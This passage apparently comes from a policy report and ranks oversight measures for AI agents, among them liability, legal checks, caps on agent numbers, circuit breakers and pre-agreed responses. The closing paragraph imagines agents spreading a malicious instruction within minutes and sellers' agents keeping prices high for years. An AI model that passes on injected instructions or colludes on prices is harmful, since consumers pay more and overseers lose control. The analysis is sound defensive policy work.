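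| 6 | Liability and insurance | Uncertain, through companies' incentives | Moderate | High, for ordinary harms |
| 7 | Legal checks while agents act | Days or weeks of putting rules into effect | High | Moderate, for fraud and disputes |
| 8 | A general cap on agent numbers | Little | Very high | Low |

Responses agreed in advance come first partly because they make the next two measures work better. A breaker is more useful if staff know what to do when it trips, and a suspension is less harmful if the clinics have already arranged to renew prescriptions by phone.

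The order of priority among these measures depends on the failure. If a malicious instruction spreads in minutes, automatic limits matter more than any plan that requires a person to act. If sellers' agents keep prices high for years, a circuit breaker may never trip, and liability becomes more important, as long as the law can reach sellers who never agreed to do so.
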